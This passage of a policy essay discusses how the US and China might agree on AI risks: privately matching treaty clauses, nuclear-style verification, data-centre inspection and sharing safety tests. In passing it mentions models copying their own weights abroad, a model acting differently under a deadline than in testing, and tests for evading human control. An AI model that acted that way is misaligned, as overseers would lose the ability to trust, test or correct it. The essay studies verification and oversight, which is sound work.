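The table shows the seven clauses that at least one state picked. The clause on biological safeguards, including its 72-hour limit, is adapted from GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*.

| Clause | Number | A would sign | B would sign | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncrewed craft fires on a crewed vessel unless a person decides on the shot | 2 | Yes | Yes | 16 |
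| No model copies its weights abroad without approval | 3 | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| Each state stops its AI agents when the other asks | 4 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Each state reports a failure of biological safeguards within 72 hours | 6 | Yes | No | 8 |
| No AI in missile-warning systems | 8 | Yes | No | 2 |
| Uncrewed craft stay 500 metres from the other's warships | 9 | No | Yes | 6 |
| Each state announces large training runs | 12 | No | Yes | 13 |

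A sees 16, 12, 3, 8 and 2 for its own clauses, and 16, 12, 3, 6 and 13 for B's. Three numbers match, so A knows that both states would sign the first three clauses. A can't tell what 6 and 13 stand for without B's key. B doesn't learn that A would accept a ban on AI in missile-warning systems, which would have suggested that A has no such AI.

But A does learn that B left that ban off its list, because A listed it and found no match. This can reveal as much as an open objection would. With the made-up percentages from the earlier weapons-ban example, A's estimate that B has AI in its warning systems would rise from 30% to 63%. The limit of five clauses per list weakens the inference somewhat, since B may have had no room for the ban.

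A can also narrow B's other two clauses down to ten possible pairs, because they must be among the five that A didn't pick. If the catalogue had contained only the seven clauses in the table, A could have worked out B's entire list. A longer catalogue would reveal less. If states could list as many clauses as they liked, the length of a list would show how willing that state was to sign them. *Private Set Intersection* (2019) describes keeping the lengths private as a challenging problem and leaves it aside, though states could hide them by padding their lists with meaningless numbers.

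A state might also cheat by listing clauses it does not intend to sign, to find out whether its rival would sign them. Each false entry uses one of its five places, which limits how much it can learn this way. The two states could promise beforehand to sign every matching clause. A cheat could still back out, but its rival would then know that it had listed the clause dishonestly.

The method's biggest limitation is that it matches only identical wording. If A's list has "unless a person decides on the shot" and B's has "under human control", the computer finds no match, even if both governments mean the same thing. They therefore have to agree on the catalogue first. Their proposals and objections at that stage would reveal the most, so a neutral author would have to write the catalogue.

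Other versions of the method reveal less. Meta's *Private matching for compute* describes one in which each side shuffles the numbers before returning them, so the parties learn only how many entries match. Governments could use it to find out whether talks were worth starting. *Finding One Common Item, Privately* (Beauregard, Xia and Rosulek, 2022) presents versions that reveal a single shared entry, which can be the one with the highest combined preference score. This would suit two governments that want to start with one modest clause. If Russia joined, the three governments should compare all their lists at once, because comparing them in pairs leaks more, as *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2020) points out.

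A mediator could do the same job with two sealed envelopes, so the encrypted version is worth the trouble only if the two governments can't find a mediator they both trust.

### When a promise needs an inspector

Some promises need no inspectors because the other side can see a breach, as with most of the rules in the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Any AI agreement should start with promises of this kind.

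Governments have their own reasons to keep some promises, such as never letting a machine start a nuclear war. A rival can accept these promises without checking them, at least while those reasons hold. But a government may sincerely want to control its systems and still fail.

Inspection is necessary when a state could gain by breaking a promise without its rival noticing. Such promises include that a person approved every shot, that a warning system contains no AI, or that a training run stayed below a certain size. The United States and China may need many of these promises or few, depending on what they want from their dialogue. Brookings cites Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who would like agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Those limits would require inspection. Brookings itself argues against treating the dialogue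 as an arms control negotiation, and an exchange of information about risks would need far less checking.

### Instruments that hide what they measure

Nuclear inspectors have long had to check weapons they weren't allowed to examine. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. The neutron patterns differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one.

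More detailed measurements could reveal how a warhead is built, so inspectors can use an *information barrier*, which the P5 glossary defines as technology or procedures that keep unrelated secrets hidden while allowing the measurements an inspection needs. Typically, a detector and a simple computer sit in a sealed box that shows a green light if the readings fit a real warhead and a red light if they don't. The inspector never sees the readings. But the warhead's owner must be sure the box isn't secretly recording them, and the inspector must be sure the owner hasn't rigged the light, so each side has reason to distrust a box the other builds.

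In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a check that avoids this problem. It uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspector starts with a warhead she trusts to be genuine, perhaps because she picked it at random from a missile on duty, and wants to know whether a second warhead is identical. The owner shines a beam of neutrons through each warhead, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. These counts would expose the design, so the owner secretly preloads each detector with a count that brings every expected total to the same figure. If 370 neutrons should reach one detector, the owner preloads it with 630, and if 200 should reach another, with 800. The inspector reads about 1,000 on every detector and learns nothing about the shape inside.

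Suppose the second warhead is a fake that lets 500 neutrons through where the real one lets 370 through. The owner could preload the detector meant for the fake with a count of 500, so that it also reads 1,000. But the inspector chooses which set of detectors goes behind which warhead after the owner has loaded both sets. Half the time, the detector meant for the fake ends up behind the real warhead and reads 870. An owner who tried this five times would have a one in 32 chance of never being caught.

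This method shows that two objects are the same. An equivalent for AI could show that the model on a navy's computers is the one the navy had tested, without revealing its weights, but it couldn't show that the test was any good. Nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that experts can compare with objective standards, and Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has nothing comparable. A warhead also stays the same from one day to the next, whereas a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in a crisis, as GPT-5.2 did when Payne gave it a deadline.

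### What outsiders can confirm about a data centre

Most recent research on AI verification concerns the large data centres where companies train and run their models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, looks at agreements that set a *compute threshold*, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would track the specialised AI chips that could provide that much power. The paper assesses only whether these checks are technically feasible and leaves aside objections about sovereignty.

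The simplest checks are the closest to being ready. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote walkthroughs, in which an auditor tells someone with a camera where to go and what to film. It rates them as relatively established but relatively invasive. Inspection by fixed video link is invasive only during setup. Either method can confirm that chips are where their owner says they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects low-tech methods to be critical if governments need verification soon. It recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, but it wouldn't help with military AI that runs on the military's own computers.

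It is harder to confirm what the chips are doing. Some chips contain a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that can show which program is running in it without exposing the data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the versions available on AI chips don't yet cover work spread over many chips, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. For now, they are better suited to small jobs, such as running an agreed test on a model that fits on one chip.

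Zero-knowledge proofs also exist for software, so a company could in principle prove that a model had passed a test without showing the model to anyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that in early 2025 the leading kind still required enormous extra computing and did not conceal the model's architecture, the overall design that a competitor might want to copy.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes keeping evidence of everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a piece of data. If the owner later altered the data, it would no longer match the code. The method provides raw evidence but doesn't determine whether anyone broke a rule. It might help after a suspected self-exfiltration, because the developer could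 show that its record of outgoing traffic was complete. Someone would still have to examine the record and recognise the weights in it.

No method easily covers everything a model does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the most promising approach is to keep a model's weights in a few monitored places and guard them even against the developer's own staff. This is impossible for the many Chinese models whose weights are already public.

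A navy couldn't use any of this to learn whether a person approved a drone's shot, so negotiators can't count on the research to verify compliance with a clause about things nobody can see. Publishing a method can also help cheats avoid detection, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges. The paper on chip exports suggests that governments could try these checks on export controls before using them in broader agreements. They would gain useful experience, but Chinese officials may be slow to trust inspection methods that the United States developed to keep chips from China.

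### Sharing safety methods

A rival may need both a reason to keep a promise and help keeping it. The Americans gave Moscow such help when they shared the basic designs of their nuclear locks. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has studied when such help succeeds, argues that a state can pass on a simple device by describing the general idea. A complicated device depends on practical knowledge that nobody has fully written down, so specialists from both countries have to work together, and they may give away more than they intended.

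Some AI safety methods are simple enough to share by description alone. An American laboratory could explain how it checks that an agent stops when told to, and Chinese engineers could build their own version without meeting the Americans. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers tests for dangerous new capabilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading human control, among the most valuable things the two countries could share. It also warns that in some areas, working out how to test for a capability is close to working out how to build it.

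| Question the test answers | What else the recipient could learn |
|---|---|
| Does an agent stop when told to? | Very little |
| Does an agent turn back when a website blocks it? | Very little |
| Do officers notice when an intelligence report contains a chatbot's mistake? | Little, if each side keeps its results secret |
| Does a drone mistake fishing boats for missile boats? | How to improve targeting, or how to fool the drone |
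| Can a model break into a computer network? | Methods of attack |
| Can a model help to design a pathogen? | Which steps are difficult, and how to get past them |

The first three tests address failures that have already occurred or nearly occurred, and they are the easiest to share. The two sides could share the methods, with each writing its own questions. Keeping the questions secret would also stop developers from training a model to pass a particular test. But if each government runs the tests in private and keeps the results to itself, neither has proof that the other's systems passed.

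Help that involves no technology is even safer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests discussing red lines, risk management frameworks and the experience of setting up a safety institute. It adds that the United States could learn from China's non-technical safety measures, so help could go both ways.

The main objection to sharing is that safety methods also make systems more useful. RAND compares them to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster. Developers found that training a chatbot to follow instructions made it safer and much more valuable. An admiral who trusts a drone to obey a recall order may send it closer to foreign ships. RAND concedes that even exchanges without technical content could have this effect.

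The strength of the objection depends on what the rival would do without help. If China is holding back a swarm because it sometimes ignores orders to stop, an American who explains how to fix it brings the swarm into service sooner. But if China is going to send the swarm to sea anyway, the same advice prevents accidents. American officials will rarely know which is true, and asking would mean asking about China's plans. They can still choose to share methods that add more safety than fighting power, such as a dependable stop command, which makes a drone easier to call off but no better at finding targets.
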